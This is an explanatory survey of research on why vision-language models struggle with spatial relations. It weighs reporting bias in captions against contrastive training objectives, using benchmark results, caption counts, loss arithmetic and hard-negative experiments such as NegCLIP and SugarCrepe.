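# How training data and training objectives shape spatial understanding in multimodal models

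## What spatial understanding is and how vision-language models are trained

Spatial understanding is the ability to judge by sight where things are, including which object is to the left of another, which is nearer, how far apart they are, and how the same scene would look from a different position. A vision-language model is a neural network that takes both images and text as input. These models have become very good at naming what a picture contains but have been much less dependable about its layout. A model may correctly list the mug, the laptop and the lamp on a desk, then place the mug on the wrong side of the laptop. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some blame the training data, because people who caption photographs rarely mention where things are. Others blame the training objective, the quantity that training adjusts the model to improve, because it may reward correct layout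 little or not at all. The two explanations are hard to separate because every finished model results from one particular combination of data and objective.

### Kinds of spatial question

In a photograph of that desk, "the mug is left of the laptop" is an image-plane relation. It depends only on positions in the flat picture, so the pixel coordinates of the two objects are enough to check it. "The mug is nearer than the lamp" is a depth relation, which depends on distance from the camera. A photograph does not record that distance directly, since a big lamp far away and a small one close up can cover the same pixels. The viewer has to infer depth from overlap, shading, converging lines and the usual size of things.

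"The lamp stands 60 centimetres from the mug" is a metric estimate, which requires more than an ordering. If everything in the scene were twice as large and the camera twice as far away, the photograph would look the same, so only outside knowledge, such as the usual size of mugs, can fix the scale. Finally, "for someone sitting across the desk, the mug is to the right of the laptop" requires perspective-taking, which means working out spatial relations from a viewpoint other than the camera's. From the camera's viewpoint, the same mug is to the left of the laptop. The viewpoint from which a speaker states a relation is its frame of reference.

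*Scaling and Beyond* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the field more coarsely, into relational reasoning (what is where) and transformation reasoning (how the layout changes when objects or viewers move). The finer division is useful because the same model can be nearly perfect on one kind of question and close to guessing on another, which a single score for "spatial reasoning" hides.

### The parts of a model

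Both common designs start with an image encoder, which turns a picture into vectors. The encoder is now usually a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into small squares and computes one vector, called a patch feature, for each. A 336-by-336-pixel image cut into squares 14 pixels wide gives a 24-by-24 grid, or 576 vectors. A transformer's attention mechanism does not by itself account for the order of the squares, so the encoder adds a position code to each one. Without these codes, a picture with its squares shuffled would be indistinguishable from the original.

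A dual encoder uses a second network to encode the caption; the best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP (2021). Each network's many vectors are reduced to one, a step called pooling, and the model scores the match between image and caption by the similarity of the two pooled embeddings. The score can reflect the difference between "mug left of laptop" and "laptop left of mug" only if the embeddings preserve it.

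*How Far are VLMs from Visual Spatial Intelligence?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard design of a text-generating model, which has three parts. The image encoder computes the patch features. A connector, often no more than a few layers, maps them into the vector space that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the converted patches and the question in one sequence and writes the answer piece by piece. For an image *I*, a question *Q*, an encoder *f* and a connector *g*, the model estimates the probability of an answer given *g*(*f*(*I*)) and *Q*. The encoder frequently comes from a dual encoder, with the pooling step removed so that the language model can receive the whole grid of patch features.

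The connector determines whether the grid reaches the language model intact. Some connectors pass on one vector per patch, while others compress the patches into fewer vectors to save computation. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that one kind of compression mixes the patches and may disrupt their arrangement. The language model traditionally processes the patches row by row as a single sequence, so in the 24-by-24 example, a patch comes 24 places after the one directly above it. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL instead gives each visual token separate position codes for height and width.

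### Training stages and what each objective rewards

Developers usually train a text-generating model in stages. They first pretrain the encoder on captioned images from the web, often hundreds of millions or more. This stage typically uses by far the most images. In the next stage, alignment, they train the connector on captioned images until the language model can use the visual vectors, often keeping the encoder and language model frozen. They then fine-tune the model on questions with example answers. At this stage they add most of the spatial question-answer data, which pairs images with questions about positions, distances, directions or viewpoints.

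Reinforcement learning is the last stage of training. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Scoring is easy for mathematics or code, but Yu and colleagues point out that spatial reasoning often lacks such a clear signal, and that many teams therefore fine-tune before using reinforcement learning. *S-Mind* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions, where the reward depends on whether the final choice is right.

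What a model learns at each stage depends on what the objective rewards. The contrastive objective used to train CLIP rewards the model for scoring each image higher with its own caption than with the other captions in the batch, the set of image-caption pairs it processes together. If only one caption in the batch mentions a mug and a laptop, the model can match it to its image by recognising the two objects, without learning how they are arranged. Yu and colleagues describe the resulting embeddings as good at capturing the gist of a picture but coarse about exact positions.

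A captioning objective trains the model to predict each word of the caption from the image and the preceding words. Any relation words in the caption contribute directly to the training loss, but the model can often guess them from language patterns. For example, after "a cup", with a table in view, "on" is a likely next word. Fine-tuning commonly applies the same word-by-word objective to answers. If the answer is the single word "left", the loss depends entirely on predicting the relation.

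Self-supervised objectives use no text. The masked autoencoder (MAE) hides most of an image's patches and is trained to reconstruct them. DINOv2, from Meta, learns largely by producing matching vectors for different crops of the same picture. This training favours local detail and shape, but it does not connect a layout to the word "behind". Generative objectives train a model to produce the picture itself, which many current systems do by removing noise from a corrupted copy with the caption as a guide. An object in the wrong place then increases the training error at every pixel it covers. The model can learn to link the layout to words only from captions that mention the layout.

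### The main tests

Six benchmarks recur throughout this literature:

- **What'sUp**: photographs of the same household objects in different arrangements, with candidate captions that differ only in the preposition.
- **VSR** (Visual Spatial Reasoning): a photograph and one sentence stating a relation, to mark true or false.
- **CV-Bench**: multiple-choice questions on photographs, some about relative position and counting, others about depth order and relative distance.
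- **EmbSpatial-Bench**: where objects are in indoor scenes as a robot moving through them would see them, including which is close and which is far.
- **VSI-Bench**: over 5,000 questions on scanned indoor scenes, by the count in *SpatialMind* (2026); the model watches a video and answers on counts, distances, room sizes, directions and routes, among the categories that *WorldMind* (2026) lists.
- **MindCube**: a few views of one scene, with questions that require joining them into a single layout.

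### Where models stood in late 2026

The simplest spatial relations are close to solved for the leading models. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on a mixture of existing tests. All ten, including three open-weight models, scored 80 to 100% on left and right in the image and 90 to 100% on which of two objects is nearer the camera. On the whole spatial set, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest at 71.6%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 69.4%, Alibaba's Qwen-Max at 68.9%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable at 67.5% and 62.0%. The 2025 scores that still circulate for general-purpose models are out of date.

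Models are much worse at metric estimates than at relative judgments. On 500 questions from 20 scenes in *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 91.6% of depth questions and 92.8% of relative-position questions, but only 27.4% of distance questions. A measurement by Huang and colleagues suggests one reason. Gemini 4 Argon's depth estimates were off by about 30% on average, but the error fell to 6.5% when the researchers multiplied each set of estimates by the single factor that fitted it best. The model had the shape of the scene roughly right but the scale wrong, and it typically placed things too near. The same correction reduced GPT-6 Astra's error from 10.4% to 3.8%. A single photograph leaves scale ambiguous, so even a model that read relative depth perfectly would still make some of these errors.

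Results are more mixed when the viewpoint changes. The same study included seven cases about what lies to the left or right of a person in the scene, each run five times. Gemini 4 Argon was right in all 35 runs. An open-weight Qwen model with 27 billion parameters got six of the seven cases wrong in every run, although it correctly judged what was in front of a person 19 times out of 20. Seven cases are few, but the pattern is too regular to be noise. Even the best models have trouble when the camera moves. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon detected all fifty object movements when the camera stayed still, but missed 26 and 37 of them, respectively, when it moved a long way between the two pictures.

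Fu and colleagues tested six general models on MindCube-Tiny, a 1,050-question version of MindCube, and on ViewSpatial, a test of perspective-taking. On MindCube-Tiny, which requires joining views together, Tencent's Hy4 scored 90.6%, GPT-6 Astra 84.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 83.9%. On ViewSpatial, all six scored between 54.8 and 57.9%. Something other than the change of viewpoint must be making the ViewSpatial questions hard, because the six scored 50 to 56% on those that keep to the camera's own viewpoint, and five of them did better on those that take a person's.

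Comparisons between models and people also give mixed results. In *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model sees a scene, reads that an object moves a given number of centimetres, and answers a question about the result. On photographs of robot workspaces, GPT-6 Astra scored 89.9% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.9%, while people scored 77.2%. Nine open models scored between 41 and 50%, where chance is 37.6%. In simulated rooms, people did best with 64.2%, against 60.2% for GPT-6 Astra, but the human score is based on only 120 answers. Model rankings change again on interactive tasks. In *SpaceAct* (2026), where a model has to act and look around in a three-dimensional environment, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 79.1, GPT-6 Astra 65.0 and Gemini 4 Argon 42.1.

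Models still do poorly on some tests that people find easy. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, collected 522 questions about what a scene implies, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. People answered 93.1% correctly and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, 53.6%. The researchers attributed 53% of 8,573 failed answers to misperceiving something visible and only 5% to faulty reasoning. On questions about whether an action is feasible or a place is within reach, most failures were misjudgments of size and fit, which again are metric estimates.

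A model that can answer a question correctly may not do so reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark dated 24 November 2026, contains 544 elementary prompts in families of four close variants. It includes a starting prompt only if people would find it easy and at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. Of the 18 models then tested, the top five answered 96 to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and variants. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

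Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. The 73% includes errors outside spatial understanding. Sample prompts include counting the mugs with no steam rising from them and giving the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Counting was also the worst ability in *HumanSightBench* (2026), where all eight models tested before GPT-6 Astra was added failed the same 61.8% of counting items in every run. A model can therefore get a spatial question wrong because it misperceives the objects, before it has to work out how they are related.

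Most of these scores predate the newest models. Claude Fable 5.2, Qwen4-Max and GPT-6.2 Astra were released between 10 and 18 November 2026. In *继GPT后，Claude 、Qwen最新模型3D能力提升*, 叶 (2026) reports marked gains in their ability to build three-dimensional scenes. Much of this involves writing code for the modelling program Blender, a different skill from working out a layout from a photograph.

### Four explanations and their remedies

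One explanation for why models are worse at understanding layout than at naming objects is that captions leave out spatial relations. This gap between what is true in a picture and what people say about it is called reporting bias. If it is the main cause, training on captions that state spatial relations should fix the problem without changing the model or its training objective.

The second explanation is that contrastive training is at fault, because a model can succeed at it by matching objects alone. If so, the model would largely ignore the extra detail in richer captions. The remedy would be to use another objective or to add hard negatives, which are wrong captions or images that differ from the right one in a single respect. For example, a wrong caption might replace "left of" with "right of", so that the model can find the match only by using the relation.

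Alternatively, the image encoder may capture the relation, but the model may lose it in pooling or never use it. In that case, a small classifier trained on the frozen patch features should recover the answer, and the fix is to change the pooling, the connector or how the language model uses the visual tokens, rather than retrain the encoder.

The last explanation is that flat images with captions cannot teach geometry, however good the captions. People who hold this view would add geometry to the training data through depth maps, multiple views with known camera positions, or simulated scenes. They think better captions for single photographs might well fix left-right confusions, but would not fix errors about distance and viewpoint.

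## The view that captions leave spatial relations out

Someone who posts a photograph of a cat and a dog will probably caption it "a cat and a dog", and rarely "a cat left of a dog". If most people caption this way, web captions give a model millions of examples of cats and dogs but almost no information about which is on which side. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this view in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*. They attribute vision-language models' weakness in spatial relations, counting, negation and the order of events to reporting bias in the training text. They argue that larger datasets will not help, because the text would still come from people with the same habits.

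### Why people leave the relation out

The argument draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's 1975 description of conversation as a cooperative activity with tacit rules, or maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose needs and no more (Quantity), state only what they have grounds to believe (Quality), be clear (Manner) and stick to what matters (Relevance). Kamath and colleagues apply these maxims to the example of the cat and the dog. Unless the reader has a reason to care about sides, "left of" is more information than the caption needs. It is also unclear, because it could mean the viewer's left or the dog's. They add that locating one animal by the other gives one of them undue importance, which they count as a breach of Quality. That maxim applies less well, since the sentence would still be true, and the argument rests mainly on Quantity and Manner.

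The argument also draws on the work of the linguist Leonard Talmy. People who state a spatial relation usually locate the smaller, more movable thing by the larger one, so "a poster above a bed" is more likely than "a bed under a poster". When two things are about the same size, neither is an obvious reference point, and people tend to leave the relation out. They would include it if they thought it answered a question the reader had. For example, a writer who knows that a cat in the picture is newly adopted can build the caption around the cat. People filling in a website's image field or doing a paid captioning task rarely have such a question to answer.

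If this is right, people should prefer relation words that do not force them to pick a side, and they do. *Getting it Right* (Chatterjee, Ben Melech Stan and colleagues, 2024) counted words in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs captioned by paid annotators. "Next" appeared about 6.2 times per hundred captions, roughly ten times as often as "left" (0.16) and "right" (0.47) combined. The counts include some non-spatial uses, but these are unlikely to account for the gap.

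### How rare the relations are

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) carried out the first large audit in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, which also introduced the What'sUp test. They searched the captions in LAION-2B for twelve spatial phrases. LAION-2B contains about two billion web images with the text that websites attach to them, and many OpenCLIP models, the open reproductions of CLIP, were trained on it. The phrases appeared in 0.64% of captions, and in 0.22% after the researchers removed non-spatial uses such as "under $25". The share for "under" alone fell from 0.27% to 0.01%.

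The spatial terms that did appear varied widely in frequency. "In front of" appeared in 0.086% of captions, while "to the left of" and "to the right of" appeared in 0.0005% each, or roughly ten thousand captions in two billion. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) made a separate count of LAION-2B, using a language model to check the matches, and also found "in front of" more than ten times as often as "left of" or "right of".

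A model would learn very little from some of the surviving captions. One photograph of star trails has a caption about the trails above and below the celestial equator, a line that is not obvious in the picture. Another image contains no bus, but its caption transcribes a joke about a bus "right behind you".

In 2026 Kamath and colleagues extended the count to four bodies of training text, using a shorter list of spatial terms: "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of". For each body of text, they read 100 matches, judged how many stated a relation that was visible in the image, and scaled the raw count down accordingly. Two of the four are the training mixes for LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo, which are open models that generate text. GPT-4 wrote much of the text in the LLaVA-1.5 mix. The mix for Molmo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, combines older academic datasets with PixMo, a collection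 for which people described images aloud.

| Training text | Share with a keyword | Estimated true spatial use | Models trained on it | Score on What'sUp (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 0.3% | 0.1% | OpenCLIP, five sizes | 26.0–30.6% |
| COCO captions | 3.7% | 3.7% | none tested | none |
| LLaVA-1.5 mix | 5.8% | 4.7% | LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B | 37.6% and 61.7% |
| Molmo mix | 3.3% | 2.2% | Molmo 7B-O and 7B-D | 75.5% and 87.6% |

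For comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION captions.

How often spatial language appears in captions depends heavily on which words are counted. The four phrases leave out "behind", "in front of", "next to" and "on". The researchers dropped "on" because web text mostly uses it in phrases like "on sale", though it states a spatial relation in "a laptop on a desk". Chatterjee and colleagues counted eleven words, including "small" and "large", and found 21 matches per hundred COCO captions and 6 per hundred in a subset of LAION. There is good support for the claim that captions almost never specify which side something is on, but it would go too far to claim that they almost never specify where anything is.

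Even when the same words are counted, the estimate depends on the cleaning. The four phrases add up to 0.29% of LAION in the raw 2023 figures, which agrees with the later estimate of 0.3%. After cleaning, the 2023 figures add up to only 0.024%, about a quarter of the later estimate of 0.1%.

The 2.2% figure for Molmo may be the most misleading. It is an average over the whole mix, including large sets of short questions, so it gives a poor idea of how much text about layout a Molmo model was trained on. *SpaRE* (Ogezi and Shi, 2025) used a small language model to judge whether each of 717,000 long PixMo descriptions contained a spatial relation. It judged that 214,000 of them (30%) did, even though in a hand check of 100 descriptions it missed nearly half of those that contained one. These descriptions average 196 words, and *SpaRE* counts far more than four phrases as spatial relations.

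### Scale, languages and instructions

Kamath and colleagues tested 32 OpenCLIP models to see whether scale alone helps. The models came in five network sizes, were trained on 80 million, 400 million or two billion captions, and saw 3, 13 or 34 billion examples during training. The error of such models on ImageNet, which tests object naming, falls steeply as training grows, but error on What'sUp did not fall at all, and the results were so scattered that a trend line barely fitted them.

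This is good evidence that more of the same captions does not help these models. It is weaker evidence about why, because all 32 models share the contrastive objective, and a fault in that objective would also keep scores flat. In the one comparison of sizes outside that family, LLaVA-1.5 improved from 37.6% to 61.7% when its language model grew from 7 to 13 billion parameters, with no change in the captions.

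Kamath and colleagues also considered whether speakers of other languages mention the spatial relations that English speakers leave out. An earlier team had translated non-English web captions into English and added them to the training data of a small OpenCLIP model. That model scored 27.4% on What'sUp, against 30.6% for the English-only version, and Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of all languages omit spatial relations. The scores don't support this conclusion, because both are close to the 25% expected from guessing, and a three-point difference on roughly 400 photographs is within sampling error. A model that makes no use of relation words would also score near chance, however many of them the translated captions contained. Counting the relation words in those captions would have been a more direct test.

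The evidence about instructions is much better. The team paid people to write captions of at least eight words for 100 COCO images, under one of four sets of instructions. Since the images stayed the same, any difference had to come from the instructions. Under COCO's original instructions, which do not ask for positions, 8 of the 100 captions contained true spatial language. The number was 17 under LLaVA-1.5's instructions, which ask for relative positions, and 21 under PixMo's. It was 14 under the team's own instructions, which asked for spatial relations, counts, negations and order in time all at once. People described spatial relations more often when asked to, as one would expect if they normally leave them out by habit.

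The request had a limited effect, though, as about four in five captions still contained none of the listed phrases. The results for the different wordings (14, 17 and 21) are too close to show which works best.

In a smaller test, reported in the paper's appendix, people captioned 50 of the images under COCO's instructions but had to write at least 50 words. Ten of the 50 captions contained spatial language, so asking for longer captions worked about as well as asking for positions. Kamath and colleagues conclude that length alone cannot fix reporting bias. That is true for negation and order in time, which still appeared in none of the captions, but a good part of the shortage of spatial relations seems to come from captions being short.

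### Does the shortage explain the scores?

Among the text-generating models in the table, the ranking goes against the theory. The Molmo mix has less than half the rate of spatial language of the LLaVA-1.5 mix, yet the weaker Molmo model beats the stronger LLaVA model by 14 points. OpenCLIP does fit the theory, since it trains on the text with the least spatial language and scores worst. But OpenCLIP models are dual encoders, and that difference could also explain their low scores.

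The argument can still be defended. Some of the spatial language in LLaVA-1.5's training data is wrong, because GPT-4 sometimes wrote "left of" where the picture showed "right of". The hand check was meant to remove such cases from the estimate, but the model still trained on them. PixMo also contains coordinates that mark where objects are, which a word count misses, and these may well give Molmo its advantage. If so, the theory is right that ordinary captions lack something, but the remedy was a different kind of label that contains no prepositions. The choice of language model also matters, since the two Molmo models share their image-text data but use different language models, and they score 12 points apart.

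Kamath and colleagues tested their remedy on counting. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, and its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary examples raised it to 50.7%. The added examples were questions from an existing dataset, because the team lacked the means to collect captions on that scale. They ran no matching experiment for spatial relations, so the link there between what captions contain and what models can do remains a correlation across a handful of models, and one of the main comparisons shows the opposite pattern.

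The absolute numbers also make it hard to believe that OpenCLIP models fail because they were trained on too few spatial captions. Even 0.1% of two billion captions is about two million, or about half a million under the stricter cleaning of 2023. LLaVA-1.5 does better than any of the OpenCLIP models, yet 4.7% of its training mix would be only 47,000 examples if the mix held a million.

The idea is more plausible for left and right, since "to the left of" and "to the right of" are each used perhaps ten thousand times. But if it is correct, models should do clearly better on the relations that people mention more often. After cleaning, "behind" remains in about a million LAION captions, roughly a hundred times as many as "to the left of". When Kamath and colleagues had two OpenCLIP models choose between "A behind B" and "B behind A" in 2023, the models averaged 52% accuracy, where guessing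 gives 50%.

The same experiment also produced the best evidence for the rarity explanation. When the researchers reworded the captions to "B with A in the background", the average rose to 67%. "Background" appears in 0.84% of LAION captions, so frequency may matter, but only above a threshold that most relations fall far short of. This evidence comes from a single word, though, and the researchers found no other that was both common and spatial.

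The remaining argument is that spatial relations are rare in relative terms, at one caption in a thousand. How much this rarity harms spatial understanding depends on the training objective, since word-by-word prediction penalises every wrong "left", whereas contrastive training usually does not. Kamath and colleagues concede in their appendix that contrastive training lets a model ignore a relation even when the caption includes it, because people tend to mention relations only after the most noticeable content.

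In 2023, Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on four million LAION captions that contained spatial prepositions. Its average score on three spatial tests rose only from 41.8% to 42.2%, where chance is 41.7%. Those captions were noisy, but cleaner ones have not helped either. In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) trained 24 CLIP models from scratch, some of them entirely on captions that stated a true relation, and all 24 stayed at chance on left and right. Missing relations in captions therefore cannot fully explain why dual encoders fail at spatial relations, though they remain a possible explanation for models that generate text.

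### Rare relations and missing combinations

A relation can also be common in a dataset but appear with only a few kinds of object. Two groups have tested this on image generators, where researchers can control exactly what the training pictures contain.

Jeong and colleagues trained small generators on rendered scenes of two spheres, each labelled with one of ten directions. In the lopsided version of the data, the most common direction made up 23% of the images and the rarest 3%. Accuracy stayed above 90% at every dataset size from 2,000 to 100,000 images, although the models had largely memorised the smallest set. The models did worse when the researchers held some combinations out of training. For example, the data might include red spheres and every direction, but no red sphere in one particular direction. Accuracy on the missing combinations fell as more were held out, and it fell more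 sharply for directions than for counts or pairs of colours. Every image had a correct label, and even the rarest direction was thousands of times more common than "to the left of" is on the web. The result shows that a moderate imbalance does little harm, but the experiment did not test whether a model can learn a relation that captions hardly ever mention.

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*, trained models on pictures of two icons, one above the other. In some training sets, certain icons appeared only on top or only at the bottom. Models trained on these sets never learned to draw new pairs reliably, and with few icons they got less than half right. A training set's coverage of the possible pairs was a poor predictor of success. Some small sets in which every icon appeared equally often in both places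 did better than larger, lopsided ones. The team also kept the pictures balanced but made the captions lopsided, for instance by never mentioning some icons first. This mostly delayed learning and did lasting harm only when there were very few icons.

This matters for the captioning theory because some of the imbalance is in the photographs. Mugs stand on tables and hardly ever under them, and new instructions to annotators won't change that. Talmy's example of posters and beds shows an imbalance in sentences, which may be the smaller problem if these results carry over from icon drawings to photographs. A mug is about as likely to be to the left of a laptop as to the right, so photographs should already be fairly balanced for these two relations. Yet Kamath and colleagues found them the hardest for both kinds of model. A lack of left and right in the captions is a more likely explanation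 for this than a lack of suitable photographs.

### Supplying the missing relations

If captions leave out spatial relations, researchers can write new ones. Chatterjee and colleagues did this for about six million images to create the SPRIGHT dataset, prompting LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the spatial relations in each image in two sentences. On COCO images, the eleven words they counted went from 21 to 305 occurrences per hundred captions.

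People who checked a sample of sentences from the new captions judged only 66.6% correct. This is about what one would expect, because the model that wrote the captions, LLaVA-1.5-13B, has poor spatial understanding, with a score of 61.7% on What'sUp.

The captions nevertheless improved an image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1. Fine-tuning on fewer than 15,000 images raised its score on a benchmark of spatial prompts from 0.151 to 0.184, and fine-tuning on only 444 images, each containing more than 18 objects, raised it to 0.213. Part of that gain came from drawing the requested objects more often. When both objects appeared, the relation was right 71% of the time, up from 63%. Keeping some ordinary captions also helped. In a separate comparison, a half-and-half mixture scored 0.178, while spatial captions alone scored 0.140, below the original model. A few hundred captions can hardly make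 up for what two billion left out, so the fine-tuning probably drew on something the generator had already learned.

Ogezi and Shi avoided the accuracy problem by using descriptions written by people who had looked at the images. They took long descriptions from three collections, including PixMo's, kept those with spatial content, and used a language model to turn them into questions and answers. This produced 3.4 million question-answer pairs on 455,000 images, with errors in about 4% of a hand-checked sample. Much larger spatial question sets now exist, but this one tests the captioning theory fairly directly because all its spatial information comes from human descriptions.

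They fine-tuned two Qwen2-VL models on it. The 2-billion-parameter model went from 44.6% to 93.4% on the part of What'sUp that tests "on", "under", "left of" and "right of", and from 70.3% to 80.8% on VSR. On 3DSRBench, a harder test of three-dimensional relations, it rose from 46.5% to 54.4%. Scores on general tests hardly changed. The 7-billion-parameter model already scored 99.5% on What'sUp before fine-tuning, but it improved from 49.2% to 57.5% on 3DSRBench.

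Ogezi and Shi take this to mean that scarce spatial data had been a key limit on these models. The improvement is large, but they report no control model trained on as many non-spatial questions, so it is unclear how much came from the spatial content and how much from practice at answering questions about images. Before this training, the small model's scores on What'sUp were also oddly uneven, at 44.6% on one half and 79.1% on the other. Both halves test left and right, so if the model simply could not tell left from right, it should have done poorly on both. Another model of the same size, InternVL2-2B, scored 86.8% on the first half without any of this data.

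InternVL2's training data may help to explain that score. Ogezi and Shi analysed the visual question-answering sets in its fine-tuning mix and found that "left" and "right" were the two most common relations, together making up 41% of the relations they counted. People rarely mention left or right when they caption a photograph, but they often do when they write questions about one. This fits the Gricean account well, since a question gives the writer a reason to state the relation.

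Detailed descriptions also leave a gap, because their writers mostly state positions from the camera's point of view. The fine-tuned models remained weak on questions about what is to a pictured person's own left or right.

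## The view that contrastive training gives no reason to learn relations

Richer captions help only if training makes a model use them. Many researchers doubt that contrastive training does this, because a model can usually find the right caption just by recognising the objects.

### What it costs to ignore "left"

Take a batch of *K* images with their captions. The model scales every pooled embedding to length one, so the dot product *s*(*i*,*j*) of the vectors for image *i* and caption *j* is their cosine similarity, which is highest when the two point the same way. The loss for image *i* is

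*L*(*i*) = −log [ exp(*s*(*i*,*i*)/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*(*i*,*j*)/*τ*) ]

The numerator contains the score of the image with its own caption, and the sum runs over all *K* captions in the batch. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption. The temperature *τ* is a small positive number that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect this probability. *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives the full objective, which includes a corresponding term that trains the model to pick each caption's image from the *K* images.

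Dividing the fraction through by its numerator gives a more convenient form, in which the sum covers only the wrong captions:

*L*(*i*) = log [ 1 + Σ exp((*s*(*i*,*j*) − *s*(*i*,*i*))/*τ*) ]

A wrong caption adds almost nothing to the sum if it scores far below the right one, and exactly 1 if the two scores are equal.

Suppose an image has the caption "a dog left of a sofa" and no other caption in the batch names both a dog and a sofa. A model that ignores "left" still scores the right caption far above the rest, so its loss on that image is close to zero. If the batch also contains "a dog right of a sofa", the model scores the two captions equally, and its loss on that image rises to log 2, or about 0.69. If only one item in a thousand has such a competing caption in its batch, ignoring the relation adds about 0.0007 to the average loss. A model that scored every caption equally in one of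 CLIP's batches of 32,768 pairs would have a loss of log 32,768, or about 10.4. Learning to tell left from right therefore reduces the loss very little compared with learning to recognise objects.

One in a thousand is a high estimate. The phrase "to the left of" is so rare in LAION-2B, by Kamath and colleagues' count, that only about one batch in seven would contain it, let alone a caption with the same two objects reversed. Matching captions to images is slightly more demanding, because a photograph captioned "our living room" may happen to show a dog to the right of a sofa, though this should be rare.

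However, the loss does not stop a model from learning relations. Chen and colleagues prove that some text encoders reach the same optimum as one that represents a sentence's structure, even though they give a caption the same vector when two of its words are swapped. By the arithmetic above, the loss penalises such an encoder whenever the swapped caption appears in the same batch with its own image. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and an idealised account of how captions are produced. It proves that these encoders exist, but not that training finds them.

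### Captions as bags of words

The best-known evidence for this view comes from *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022). *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) defines a bag-of-words model as one that treats its input as an unordered set of concepts. Such a model can't distinguish "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse".

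Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a test called ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) with more than 50,000 cases. Its relation part pairs each of 23,937 images with a true caption and a copy that swaps the two objects, so guessing gives 50%. CLIP averaged 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs, while BLIP, another model of the time, scored 66% and 56%. In the order part, models had to pick the original caption from a set that also held four scrambled versions, so guessing gives 20%. CLIP picked correctly for 46% of COCO captions and 59% of captions from Flickr30k, another photograph collection. These scores are poor, but a model that ignored word order entirely could not beat chance, so calling CLIP a "bag of words" is an exaggeration.

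The team then asked why the usual tests had not exposed the problem. They scrambled the words of every caption in the two collections, or cut the images into strips or squares and shuffled the pieces, and had models match images to captions as before. Most models did only slightly worse. Contrastive training is also a matching task, so the team argued that a model can reach a low loss without using word order, and that training therefore does little to make it learn word order. They also cited an earlier experiment in which contrastive models trained on unordered words instead of captions lost little accuracy at classifying images.

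These results show that matching rarely requires word order. They don't show that this is why CLIP is bad at relations, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues propose as a hypothesis. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) accepts the same explanation for CLIP's trouble with "not", but also attributes the trouble to the rarity of negated captions. The two causes are compatible. The average penalty for ignoring a word is roughly 0.69 times the share of items whose rival differs only in that word. Captions that mention more relations raise this penalty only if they also bring close rivals into the same batch.

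### Hard negatives, and tests that a blind model can pass

An obvious remedy is to create the rival captions deliberately. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained NegCLIP by fine-tuning CLIP on COCO with a wrong version of every caption in the batch, made by swapping two nouns, adjectives, verb phrases or similar parts. They also added images that closely resembled those already in the batch. Because a wrong version of its caption is always present, a model that ignores word order incurs a penalty of up to 0.69 for every image, roughly a thousand times the average penalty in the example. NegCLIP scored much higher than CLIP on ARO and did almost as well on ordinary classification and retrieval.

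Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues found in *SugarCrepe* (2023) that much of this gain came from a flaw in the tests: many wrong captions, such as "the grass is eating the horse", can be rejected without seeing the picture. Two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks grammar, beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten existing benchmark tasks by choosing the better-sounding caption. A model trained on mangled captions can therefore score well by learning to recognize them.

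Their replacement test, SugarCrepe, has 7,512 cases. ChatGPT wrote fluent, sensible wrong captions, people removed any that happened to be true, and the team balanced the rest so that neither plausibility nor grammar revealed the correct caption. The blind models fell to about 50%, which is chance. NegCLIP still beat CLIP on captions with two objects or two attributes exchanged, scoring 75.3% against 63.3%, while people scored 99.5%. But fine-tuning CLIP on COCO without hard negatives already gave 70.8%, so the negatives added less than five points.

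SugarCrepe covers relations and attributes of every kind. The most useful figures for spatial relations alone come from *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025), which tested both models on What'sUp and on spatial questions about photographs from two annotated collections, COCO and Visual Genome.

| Test | CLIP | NegCLIP | Chance | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations | 63% | 81% | 50% | Yuksekgonul and colleagues |
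| ARO, COCO word order | 46% | 86% | 20% | Yuksekgonul and colleagues |
| SugarCrepe, exchanged words | 63.3% | 75.3% | 50% | Hsieh and colleagues |
| What'sUp | 31.9% | 33.2% | 25% | Kang and colleagues |
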